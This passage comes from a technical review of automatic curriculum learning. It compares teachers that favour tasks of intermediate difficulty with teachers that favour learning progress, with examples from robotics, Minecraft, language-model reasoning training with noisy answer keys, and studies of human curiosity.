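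This assumption fails for the coin flip. The student's actions don't affect the result, so the slope is zero while the variance is at its maximum. The table applies the rule to the five tasks, using their success rates from the second period. The last column gives the probability that four attempts include both a success and a failure, which is 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

| Task | Success rate | Variance | Chance of a label in the band |
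|---|---|---|---|
| A (mastered) | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| B (improving) | 0.3 | 0.21 | 75% |
| C (coin flip) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% |
| D (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| E (out of reach for now) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The rule correctly discards A and D, which a teacher based on prediction error would get wrong for a beginner. But it picks the coin more often than B, and once the student has mastered B, only the coin will remain of the two tasks originally in the band. More careful measurement wouldn't help, because the coin's true success rate is 0.5. The card game in which good play wins at most 60% of the time would also stay in the band forever, even after the student could no longer improve with practice.

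How much practice this wastes depends on how common such tasks are. Goal GAN is designed to spread its goals evenly over the band of intermediate difficulty, so a small region of goals with random outcomes would take up little practice at first. Its share would grow as the student mastered everything else, and it would take practice away from difficult goals that the student had only just become able to achieve.

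Goal GAN's experiments, including those in the paper's appendices, contained impossible goals but no goals decided by chance, so the good results don't show how the method handles chance. In one appendix, Florensa and colleagues replaced the intermediate-difficulty band with learning progress in the ant environments and found very similar learning, although measuring progress took extra attempts. This is expected when the student can master every goal it can reach, because it is then usually improving on the goals where its results are mixed. The two rules should differ on goals decided by chance.

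### Other ways to find the middle

Later methods keep the aim of intermediate difficulty but estimate it differently, and this changes how they should treat a coin.

In *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023) consider Goal GAN prone to instability because its generator can drift far from anything the student can reach. Their method, SVGG, explicitly favours goals with uncertain outcomes. It trains a network to predict the student's success on each goal and maintains a set of candidate goals, or "particles". One force pulls the particles towards goals of medium predicted difficulty, and another pushes them apart so that they cover different areas. A second model, trained on the states the student has visited, steers the particles away from goals that are probably invalid.

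Castanet and colleagues report better coverage than earlier methods on problems that are hard to explore, and of the five difficulty settings they compared, the medium one worked best. But they target the goals whose success is most unpredictable, which would include a goal decided by a fair coin flip. The check for valid goals wouldn't exclude such a goal, since the student reaches it half the time.

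*Value disagreement sampling* (VDS) should be better at eventually avoiding the coin. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020) train several networks to estimate the total reward the student can expect when it pursues a given goal. The teacher picks goals with probability proportional to the standard deviation of these estimates. The estimates should agree for easy and impossible goals, and differ for goals that the student has only begun to reach by accident. After many coin flips they should also agree, like the predictions of Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta's forward models. The disagreement may not vanish completely, because each network keeps training on its own random batches of results.

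Zhang and colleagues tested VDS on 18 robot and maze tasks, with five seeds each, and found that it learned faster than the alternatives on most of them. They compared it with Goal GAN on the two ant environments from the Goal GAN paper. VDS learned faster than Goal GAN, but so did a student that practised random goals with *hindsight experience replay*, which stores a failed attempt a second time as a successful attempt to reach wherever the student ended up. This gives the student useful rewards even on goals that are far too hard, so it weakens the main reason for practising goals of intermediate difficulty. Goal GAN ran with its original learning algorithm, which didn't use hindsight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of goal selection.

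The most recent of these methods, *TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, AAMAS 2026), comes close to measuring progress. It is also based on the belief that goals should be neither too easy nor too hard. For each of 1,000 sampled goals, the teacher records the student's estimated reward at ten successive times, calculates the variance of these estimates, and favours the goals with the highest variance. The estimate for a coin flip should settle, after which the goal loses its priority. On 11 tasks with binary rewards, using seven seeds, TEACH learned faster than VDS and three other methods.

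Chaudhary and Behera argue that the variance over a window is less sensitive to noisy estimates than a simple difference between two times. But noise still raises the score. If a goal's true value never changes but each estimate has an independent random error with variance σ², the expected score over ten estimates is 0.9σ². A goal whose estimate climbs steadily by 0.1 over the same window scores about 0.001, the same as the expected score of a constant goal whose errors have a standard deviation of about 0.034. Lengthening the window doesn't remove the noise from the score.

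### Pass rates in language-model training

The same rule has become common in training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, usually in mathematics or programming, and a program checks each against an answer key or a set of tests. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, and they call the success rate, here the share of correct answers, the *pass rate*. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the usual practice as keeping questions with an intermediate pass rate.

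One reason is the popularity of *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), an algorithm that judges each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. The training signal for an answer, its *advantage*, is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though generating the answers took computing time.

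When a share p of the answers in a group is correct, the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)). *Learning on the Job* (2025) concludes from a similar argument that a teacher should choose questions with a 50% success rate to get the strongest signal. The average is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.92 at 0.3 and still 0.6 at 0.1, so this argument gives a strong reason to avoid pass rates near 0 or 1 but only a weak one to aim for exactly 0.5.

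Experiments also support this view. In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared questions of different difficulty across several models and datasets, and found that those with a pass rate of about 50% needed the fewest samples. Finding such questions takes a lot of computation if the model has to answer each one repeatedly first, so their method trains a second network to predict the pass rate. It identified suitable questions 12.1 times faster than repeated answering on one set of mathematics problems and 16.9 times faster on another. Gao and colleagues report that the method either achieved the best final performance or matched its rivals in much less time.

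Others have since found similar benefits. An independent version of this method, used as a baseline in *HeaPA* (2026), scored 50.3 on the DAPO-MATH set of mathematics problems, substantially better than plain GRPO. Zeng et al. (2026), in *CurES*, use an analysis of gradients to decide which questions to ask and how many answers to generate for each. Their method beat GRPO by 3.30 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 4.82 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. It also produced larger gradients in three of four comparisons, which *CurES* presents as a sign that the chosen questions were more informative. That is plausible for mathematics with correct answer keys, but a question marked at random would also produce large gradients, and they would point in no useful direction.

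#### Is the middle the best place to stay?

A newer experiment suggests that the target band of difficulty should move during training. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) divided questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, into five bands of difficulty. They kept re-estimating the pass rates during training because the difficulty of individual questions changed as the model did. One curriculum always drew on the middle band. The other moved in stages from the easiest band to harder ones. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

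| Curriculum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Middle band throughout | 0.6449 ± 0.0024 |
| In stages, up to the fourth band | 0.6591 ± 0.0077 |
| In stages, up to the fifth and hardest band | 0.6405 ± 0.0053 |

Going one band beyond the middle gained 1.4 percentage points, and going further erased the gain. With three seeds, a difference of this size is only suggestive. The staged curriculum also included easier questions at the start, so Li and colleagues can't attribute the whole gain to the harder band. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the questions with the strongest immediate signal always produce the best final model. Useful difficulty, as defined earlier, depends on final performance, which the gradient at a single step doesn't measure.

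#### How reliable is a pass rate of zero?

Filters on the pass rate usually discard questions that the model never answers correctly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter, applied before training, that uses 16 answers per question from both a weak model and a strong one. It removes questions that the weak model gets right at least 15 times. It also removes questions that the strong model never gets right, on the grounds that their answer keys may be wrong.

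Sixteen failures are weak evidence that a question is hopeless, because a model with a true pass rate of 1% will fail all sixteen times in 85% of cases. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found this sort of error when it re-examined an earlier study of unlearnable problems, whose procedure excludes questions that never earned a reward during training. The procedure removed 218 questions, but the model solved 116 of them at least once in a later evaluation that allowed 128 answers per question.

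### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

A pass rate measures agreement with the grader, so an error in the answer key changes which questions look suitable. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish two cases. If the model never produces the key's wrong answer, every attempt earns 0 and GRPO gets no signal from the question. If the model sometimes produces it, the pass rate is intermediate and training rewards the mistake. A filter that keeps questions with intermediate pass rates would remove the first kind of question but keep the second, which does more harm.

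Yang and colleagues measured the first case by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems, with some of the answer keys replaced by text the model was unlikely to write. They also tested a repair method that replaces a key with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and has stayed the same from one round to the next. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training.

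| Share of wrong keys | GRPO | GRPO with key repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 |

The model learned nothing false from these keys, but its score without repair fell by 8.4 points as their share rose from 10% to 50%. Filtering them out would avoid the wasted attempts, but the model still couldn't practice on those problems. The repair recovered almost all of the loss. It relies partly on detecting an upward trend, so it uses a kind of learning progress to correct the grader. When the wrong keys were answers the model sometimes produced, the repair raised the average by 3.9 points on the same benchmarks.

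Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much damage such keys do. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data behind one of those claims and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. They removed these and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining wrong answers, which the same model had generated. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower than after training on clean data on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems.

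They also tested whether better algorithms could compensate when half the answer keys were wrong. One of the five algorithms, dynamic sampling, applies the intermediate-difficulty rule directly by discarding questions when the model's answers are all right or all wrong. None of the five did noticeably better than plain GRPO, and all remained more than 3% below GRPO with clean data on MATH-500. Ordinary human errors also reduced accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected mistakes in 372 of a sample of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original version were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

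Questions that a model can guess pose a slightly different problem from coin flips. A true-or-false question also produces mixed results at first, but its answer key stays the same. The model can learn which answer earns the reward without learning to reason, and the question then leaves the band of intermediate difficulty. A grader that marked at random would be closer to a coin flip, because the pass rate would stay the same whatever the model learned.

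The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from Zhu and Kang, who used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the answer key for each problem. Although a model should rarely match such a number, accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model, and they stopped the training early because performance was collapsing. Training with a grader that checked only whether the model had put its answer in the required box worked at least as well as training with the wrong keys.

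Random errors by the grader may be less harmful than wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang cite an earlier study in which a model still improved substantially on MATH-500 with up to 40% of its rewards flipped at random. They argue that random flips poorly represent real training, where the grader usually follows fixed rules and a faulty answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time.

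## The view that learning progress separates the learnable from the noisy

A coin flip stays in the band of intermediate difficulty because its success rate never changes. Researchers who favour learning progress see the same fact as a reason to drop it. A student's results stay level on tasks that are mastered, impossible or purely random. A teacher that favours tasks with a steep learning curve therefore avoids all three, without needing a target range of success rates or an estimate of the noise in each task.

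In the five-task example, learning progress is 0.1 for B and 0 for the other four tasks, so a teacher that knew the true rates would choose B. Task E also scores 0, which is one reason most of these teachers still set random tasks some of the time.

The teacher really wants to know about progress that the student hasn't made yet. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a paper on agents built from language models, define the learning progress on a goal g over the next k episodes as

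LP = P(t + k) − P(t)

where P(t) is the student's probability of reaching g at time t. Nobody can observe P(t + k) in advance, so most methods use P(t) − P(t − k) instead and assume that the student will go on improving where it has improved lately. This assumption is weakest at the two ends of a learning curve. Just before a student begins to improve, its past progress is zero, and just after it has mastered a task, its past progress is high although it has nothing left to gain.

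### From prediction errors to falling errors

The idea goes back to the second of Schmidhuber's 1991 papers. He built a system of four neural networks on top of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions lead to reward. One part estimated how reliable the system's predictions were, and the reward was the expected rate at which that reliability changed. In an artificial environment with some randomness, the system could do better than earlier systems that trained their models by methods such as random search.

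Developmental roboticists took up the idea in the 2000s. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, describe a robot that first spent time in easily learned situations, then moved to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give a fuller account of the method, usually called IAC.

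IAC has to deal with a problem that the two dice illustrate. A student that learns the loaded die's odds sees its average surprise fall from 2.58 bits to 2.16. But a student that already knows both dice sees exactly the same fall when it puts down the fair die and picks up the loaded one. If the student simply compared its recent errors with its earlier ones, it could earn a reward for progress by switching between noisy and quiet situations. IAC therefore compares errors only within groups of similar situations:

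1. The robot records each situation, meaning its sensor readings and the action it took, along with the error of its prediction.
2. It divides these records into *regions* of similar situations, and splits a region in two when the region has collected too many records.
3. For each region, it calculates LP = (average error in an earlier period) − (average error in the latest period).
4. It usually picks the action that leads to the region with the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

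With one region per die, the fair die scores 0 and the loaded die scores up to 0.42 bits until the student has learned its odds. If one region contained both dice, the false progress would return.

### Measures of progress for neural networks

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks that learn to predict sequences of symbols. They treated the choice of task as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each task corresponds to a machine, and the network's progress on the task corresponds to the payout. Because progress on a task changes as the network learns, they used a bandit algorithm that can shift its preference over time, and reserved 5% of the choices for random tasks. They also divided progress by the time an example took to process, to favor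 tasks that gave more progress per hour of training.

They tested several ways to measure the reward. In the table, x is the training example and x′ is a fresh example. L and L′ are the network's *loss*, a measure of how poorly it predicts an example, before and after training on x.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Prediction gain | L(x) − L′(x) |
| Gradient prediction gain | ‖∇L(x)‖², an approximation to prediction gain |
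| Self prediction gain | L(x′) − L′(x′), with x′ from the same task |
| Target prediction gain | L(x′) − L′(x′), with x′ from the final task |
| Mean prediction gain | L(x′) − L′(x′), with x′ from a randomly chosen task |
| Variational complexity gain | KL(P′‖Q′) − KL(P‖Q) |
| L2 gain | ‖θ′‖² − ‖θ‖² |

The last two measure how much more complex the network has become instead of how much better it predicts. For variational complexity gain, the network keeps a probability distribution P over its weights, and KL measures how far P is from a simple reference distribution Q. The prime again marks the values after training. L2 gain uses the size of the weights θ instead, which takes less computation. Both assume that added complexity is worthwhile only if it compresses the data by more than the complexity added. Pure noise can't be compressed, so training on it should not make the network more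 complex. Graves and colleagues also tested gradient approximations to both complexity measures.

Prediction gain is the simplest measure, but noise inflates it. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads, and moves to 0.55. Its surprise at that same flip falls from 1 bit to 0.86, a gain of 0.14 bits. At the next flip its average surprise is slightly higher than before, at 1.007 bits, so the model has become worse. Graves and colleagues derive the general result for small training steps of size α:

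expected prediction gain = α‖average gradient‖² + α × (variance of the gradient)

The first term is true progress, and the second increases with variability, so between two tasks with equal true progress, a teacher based on prediction gain will favor the noisier one. Self prediction gain removes this bias by testing the model on an example it hasn't just trained on, but its estimates are more erratic because they depend on two random examples instead of one.

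To see whether the measures favour structure over noise, Graves and colleagues generated eleven sets of text from statistical models of the King James Bible. The simplest model used no context to choose each character, and the most elaborate used up to ten preceding characters. Text from the simpler models is harder to predict and contains less to learn. Most of the measures moved the teacher towards the structured text. The complexity measures generally did so quickly, although one seemed to move it back to the least structured text later in training. With the prediction measures, the shift was slower and less certain. The experiment is a weak test of learning speed, because direct practice on the most structured text was already the best strategy.

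A curriculum could help more in the other tests. In one, a network had to repeat a sequence of symbols up to 13 times. The 169 tasks differed in the length of the sequence and the number of repeats. Training on the hardest task alone failed completely. The gradient version of variational complexity gain reached a solution about twice as fast as random choice among the tasks, while gradient prediction gain did much worse than random choice. On 20 types of question about short stories, plain prediction gain was the best measure despite its bias. Graves and colleagues call random choice a "surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggest that the tasks on which the network improves fastest also produce the largest gradients, so these tasks dominate training even if the teacher doesn't favour them.

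#### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen and colleagues developed a similar approach at about the same time and included reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward for setting a task is the change in the student's score since it last practised that task:

r = x(now) − x(last time)

When this reward is added up over one task, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first. The teacher that collects the most progress over a whole course therefore also produces the highest sum of final scores.

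A single change in score is a noisy measure of progress, so Matiisen and colleagues compared four ways to smooth it:

- The *Online* algorithm keeps a running average Q of the changes on each task, and updates it by Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q.
- The *Naive* algorithm sets the same task several times in a row and fits a straight line to the scores. The slope of the line replaces r.
- The *Window* algorithm fits the line to the last few scores on each task, whenever they occurred, so it doesn't have to repeat a task that is going nowhere.
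- The *Sampling* algorithm stores recent changes for each task, draws one at random from each store, and sets the task with the highest draw.

They also used the absolute value of progress, so that forgetting counts too. Gains and losses then no longer cancel out, so a score that drops from 0.5 to 0.4 and recovers counts as 0.2 of progress. Even so, the change improved almost all the algorithms when the student was a network learning to add numbers of up to nine digits. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, later urged psychologists to make the same change to their models of human curiosity.

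The automatic teachers beat the best hand-made curriculum for addition when one setting controlled the length of both numbers. When the teacher chose the two lengths separately, the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and choosing lengths at random was competitive. In the Minecraft mazes, the Window algorithm matched the hand-made curriculum on the four-room maze, while training on a random mixture of mazes made slow progress. No single algorithm was best in every test, and the results come from three runs per method.

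### Learning progress over a continuous range of tasks

These methods assume a short list of tasks that the student practises again and again. The simulated walkers of Portelas and colleagues faced tracks defined by continuous settings, such as the height and spacing of the stumps, so the teacher would practically never set the same track twice. Their algorithm, ALP-GMM, estimates progress from pairs of similar tasks and then looks for areas where progress is high. "GMM" stands for *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes a cloud of points as a small number of bell-shaped clusters. The algorithm runs as follows:

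1. The teacher sets 250 random tasks to start its record.
2. After each task, it searches the whole record for the most similar earlier task and calculates ALP = |new reward − old reward|.
3. It keeps the latest 250 tasks and their ALP values in a window.
4. It fits several mixtures to the points in the window, using from two to ten clusters. Each point combines a task's settings with its ALP. The teacher keeps the mixture with the best score on a standard criterion that penalises unnecessary clusters.
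5. For each of the next 250 tasks, it picks a random task with a probability of 20%. Otherwise it picks a cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's average ALP, and draws a task from it.
6. It fits new mixtures and repeats step 5 until training ends.

Suppose the walker earned a reward of 40 early on, on a track with stumps 1.0 high, and now earns 190 on one with stumps 1.05 high. The new track gets an ALP of 150, so the teacher will set more tracks like it. On two impossible tracks, the walker might earn −98 and −101, for an ALP of only 3.

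Portelas and colleagues compared ALP-GMM with two other progress-based teachers. RIAC, a descendant of IAC, divides the range of tasks into boxes. Their version tries to split a box once it holds 200 tasks, looking for a cut that separates high progress from low while leaving a good number of tasks on each side. Covar-GMM uses clusters, as ALP-GMM does, but measures progress by how strongly reward rises with time within the current window. It ignores forgetting and can't detect progress that takes longer than the window.

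#### Walkers on impossible ground

The walker earned rewards for moving forwards, lost some for exerting its joints, and received −100 if its head hit an obstacle. A track counted as mastered if the walker's total reward exceeded 230. Portelas and colleagues periodically paused training to test the walker on 50 types of track from across the original range.

They then raised the maximum stump height in the training tasks from 3 to 4 and 5, which added more and more tracks that the walker could not cross. The table shows the percentage of the original test tracks that the walker had mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs per entry.

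| Teacher | Stumps up to 3 | Stumps up to 4 | Stumps up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP-GMM | 39.6 | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Covar-GMM | 33.3 | 27.6 | 24.1 |
| RIAC | 32.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| Random choice | 18.2 | 17.4 | 12.6 |

With stump heights up to 5, ALP-GMM lost 13% of its original performance, compared with 28% for Covar-GMM, 36% for RIAC and 31% for random choice. Portelas and colleagues treat ALP-GMM as robust partly because its loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), but this is weak evidence of no loss because individual runs varied widely. The comparison between teachers is more convincing, because ALP-GMM remained significantly better than all the others at both of the greater maximum heights.

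These added tracks were impossible, so luck did not decide whether the walker crossed them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning progress avoids impossible tasks, but it hardly tests whether learning progress avoids noisy ones. The stumps on each track did vary slightly at random around the chosen height, so chance had some effect on the rewards, and step 2 counts a difference due to chance as progress.

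The benefit of ALP-GMM also depended on the student. Portelas and colleagues included an expert curriculum that started with the easiest tracks and moved to harder ones whenever the average reward over the last 50 tasks exceeded 230. The short-legged walker, for which most tracks were impossible, mastered more than 20% of the test tracks with the expert curriculum, compared with 14.9% with ALP-GMM, 10.6% with Covar-GMM and 8.6% with RIAC. The expert curriculum was built with knowledge of which tracks were easy, which the other methods had to discover.

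With the normal walker, the expert curriculum led for the first 10 million steps, then got worse and finished significantly below ALP-GMM. It ended up setting only the hardest tracks, and the walker forgot the easier ones. A larger four-legged walker mastered nearly all the tracks even when the teacher chose them at random, so choosing them by learning progress gave no benefit.

The final test, *Hexagon Tracks*, was harder. The tracks have 12 settings, two of which change only the colour of the obstacles, and no combination of settings makes a track trivially easy. The four-legged walker trained on them for 80 million steps. The expert curriculum was well ahead for the first 20 million steps, but by the end ALP-GMM had reached 80% of the test tracks and the expert curriculum 68%. Random choice did worse than every progress-based teacher.

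### Minecraft items and the jungle problem

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) used tasks that involve luck. The agent had five minutes to obtain a Minecraft item that the teacher chose from a list of 107. Some items, such as dirt, lie on the ground, while others, such as diamond tools, require the agent to obtain a long series of other items first.

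They chose learning progress over intermediate difficulty because of cases like jungle planks, which an agent can collect only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, a perfect agent has a success rate of 20%, and a curriculum with a typical band of intermediate difficulty would keep training on the task forever. The success rate rises while the agent is learning to collect the planks and levels off when it has nothing more to learn, so learning progress falls to about zero.

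The teacher tracks this with two running averages of success on each task. The first, p_fast, follows recent results. The second, p_slow, smooths p_fast in the same way again, so it lags further behind. The *bidirectional* measure of progress is

|p_fast − p_slow|

and the *unidirectional* measure counts only increases, so it is zero whenever p_fast is below p_slow. On a steadily rising curve, the gap between the averages is proportional to the slope. When success levels off, p_slow catches up and the gap closes. The amount of smoothing is a compromise, because averages that react too quickly measure mostly noise, while very slow ones miss recent changes.

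To turn this measure into a curriculum, the teacher first gives more weight to changes at low success rates, because Kanitscheider and colleagues cared more about going from 0.01% to 5% on a new item than from 95% to 99.99% on an old one. A task without progress still scores zero, however low its success rate. The teacher then gives about 90% of the practice to the 20% of tasks with the highest scores.

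Most versions of the agent also received an exploration bonus for picking up items other than the one the teacher had named. The table gives the number of items that the agent obtained in more than 5% of attempts.

| Choice of tasks | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17 |
| Random | All items | 43 |
| Random | Only items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Unidirectional progress | Only items not yet learned | 79 |
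| Bidirectional progress | Only items not yet learned | 82 |

The bonus, which rewards novelty, accounts for most of the improvement. With it, the agent learned 70 items when tasks were chosen at random and about 12 more when they were chosen by bidirectional progress. The team later realised that the list of goals also included six items that were impossible to obtain.

The unidirectional version was unstable. As the agent got better at finding saplings, the teacher set more sapling tasks, and the agent spent more time on the surface. This improved its results on other surface items, so the teacher set those too, while the agent forgot how to find things underground. The number of items fell sharply and recovered only 1,000 to 2,000 training updates later, when the teacher detected progress underground again. With the bidirectional measure, the teacher set tasks again as soon as the agent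 showed signs of forgetting them.

Kanitscheider and colleagues report only one run of each version of the agent, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. They say that runs differed little, and describe the study as "partial work". With one run each, a difference of three items between the two progress measures is weak evidence that either is better, but the repeated collapses of the unidirectional version are harder to explain by chance.

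### Progress for agents built on language models

An agent that understands instructions may face thousands of goals, too many to test regularly. MAGELLAN, the method of Gaven and colleagues, lets the agent's language model predict how likely it is to succeed. The model reads the goal, and a small network on top converts its internal representation of the goal into a probability of success, C(g). Training on recent successes and failures keeps the estimate up to date. The method also stores earlier versions of the estimator, and calculates

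ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

Because similar goals have similar representations, a success at growing one plant also raises the estimate for growing others, even if the agent hasn't tried them.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects, grows plants with water, and feeds animals to make them grow. They used 25,000 goals, and 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something necessary. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to grow the plants that feed the lion's prey. Only 0.1% of the goals, about 25, involved growing carnivores. The agent had 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, so a teacher that treats each goal separately has little data on each.

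Over eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category of goal. Random choice and a version of ALP that tracked each goal separately both fell short. On goals outside the training set, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking, whose estimate for every new goal starts at zero.

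The agent learned even faster with a teacher that was given the goal categories in advance than with MAGELLAN. Gaven and colleagues had put all the impossible goals in a separate group for this teacher, so its random exploration wasted little time on them. They note that the same teacher would fail completely if each group mixed possible and impossible goals. When they replaced all the goals while the agent was making no progress on any of them, this teacher also found new goals to learn sooner than MAGELLAN. MAGELLAN matched it when the agent was already learning to grow carnivores, because MAGELLAN could identify the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones.

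Little-Zoo contains no randomness, so this is another strong result on impossible tasks that doesn't test the claim about noise. The language model was also small by current standards, with 248 million parameters.

#### Curricula that measure something else

Some curricula for training language models to reason use terms like "learning gain" for a quantity other than learning progress. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorts questions into categories and uses a bandit to choose among them. It estimates the learning gain of each category by the average size of its GRPO-style advantages. That average peaks at a success rate of 0.5, so the method is a version of the intermediate-difficulty rule.

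*DUMP* (2025) uses the same quantity to choose among whole datasets and adds a bonus for datasets the teacher has rarely tried. Neither method compares the model's results at two different times.

*Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses a measure closer to learning progress. It groups questions by the number of reasoning steps they need, for instance one to three, four or five, and six or more. After training on a group, the teacher measures the model's accuracy on validation questions, subtracts a baseline, and adds the difference to the running average from Matiisen and colleagues' Online algorithm. If the baseline reflects the model's earlier accuracy on the same group, the difference for a randomly graded group should average zero, however large the group's advantages are.

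### What people choose when one activity is random

Supporters of learning progress often point to human curiosity, and psychologists have tested whether people follow learning progress when they explore. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. In each round, a player chose a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second also had an irrelevant feature, and the third required a combination of two features. In the fourth, the food was random every time, so practice could not help.

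Everyone first played 15 rounds with each family and then 250 rounds in which they chose the family themselves. Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play however they liked.

Players told to learn spent 36.9% of their free rounds on the random family, compared with the 25% an equal split would give, and less than 25% on each of the two easiest families. Players without a goal spent 23.4% of their rounds on the random family and preferred the easiest family, on which they spent 33.0%. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since people who expect a test on all four families have a reason to keep working on the one they get wrong most often. The group with instructions also learned more overall, with 88 players mastering all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other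 group.

Ten and colleagues then looked for the rule behind each player's choices. They modelled the appeal of a family as

appeal = w₁ × (recent success rate) + w₂ × (recent learning progress)

Both quantities came from the player's last 15 guesses about that family, with progress measured as the difference between the earlier and later parts. A model with both terms fitted the choices better than a model with either alone, and was the best model for more than 70% of players in each group. People therefore seem to notice their own progress as well as their error rate, whether or not anyone has asked them to learn.

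Some players mainly followed their errors and chose whatever they got wrong most. They were especially drawn to the random family, and from about round 80 they increasingly chose it over the hardest learnable one. Players who mainly followed their progress did this less or not at all. Of the players who followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who followed errors.

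This is the most direct evidence that attention to progress helps a learner leave a random task, but it is only a correlation. Players who quickly understood the third family would have seen progress there and stayed, so their ability might explain both their choices and their results.

Progress also held people's attention in other experiments. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress. When they left, both the progress they expected elsewhere and the novelty of the options influenced where they went next. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), the same team reports a similar pattern in 102 children who guessed where cartoon characters were hiding. Both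 studies used patterns that people could learn despite some noise, so they are better evidence about why people stay with a task than about whether they abandon pure noise.

In *The Neuroscientific Basis of Flow*, Lu, van der Linden and Bakker (2024) studied how absorbing such tasks feel. *Flow* is a state of complete concentration on an activity. Their 52 participants poured juice for three gnomes, guessing how much each one wanted, and got feedback on how far off they were. One gnome changed its order only after the player got it right, so errors fell again and again. Another always wanted the same amount, so errors soon became small and stayed that way. The third wanted a random amount every time. Lu and colleagues accepted less precise answers for the random gnome, and players rated all three as equally challenging.

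| Gnome's order | Perceived progress | Flow | Distraction | Average tries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after each success | 5.25 | 4.69 | 3.18 | 3.4 |
| Always the same | 3.66 | 4.01 | 3.79 | 6.9 |
| Random | 2.19 | 2.99 | 4.78 | 5.3 |

Players felt the most flow and the least distraction with the gnome that gave them steady progress. They also succeeded most often with that gnome, so some of the effect may come from success. But success can't explain the whole pattern, because players got more answers right with the random gnome than with the unchanging one and still found the random one less absorbing. The study shows that people lose interest in random tasks, but it didn't test whether they avoid them, because players couldn't choose their gnome. In Ten and colleagues' experiment, where players could choose, those who wanted to learn often kept choosing a random task.

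## The view that outside knowledge of the tasks is needed

Even a teacher that measured learning progress perfectly could waste most of the student's time, because a student can make real progress on tasks that aren't worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is a new task that the agent can learn, and it never runs out of arrangements.

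In the five-task example, B was the only task with any progress. Suppose we add 99 tasks that improve just as fast as B but lead nowhere. A teacher that sets tasks in proportion to progress will then give B 1% of the practice. The student's learning curves don't distinguish B from the added tasks. B matters because the student needs it for E, and early on the teacher can only learn this from a source other than the scores. Researchers first supplied such knowledge by hand, as a list of prerequisites, and later asked language models for it.

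### Prerequisites and the mastering rate

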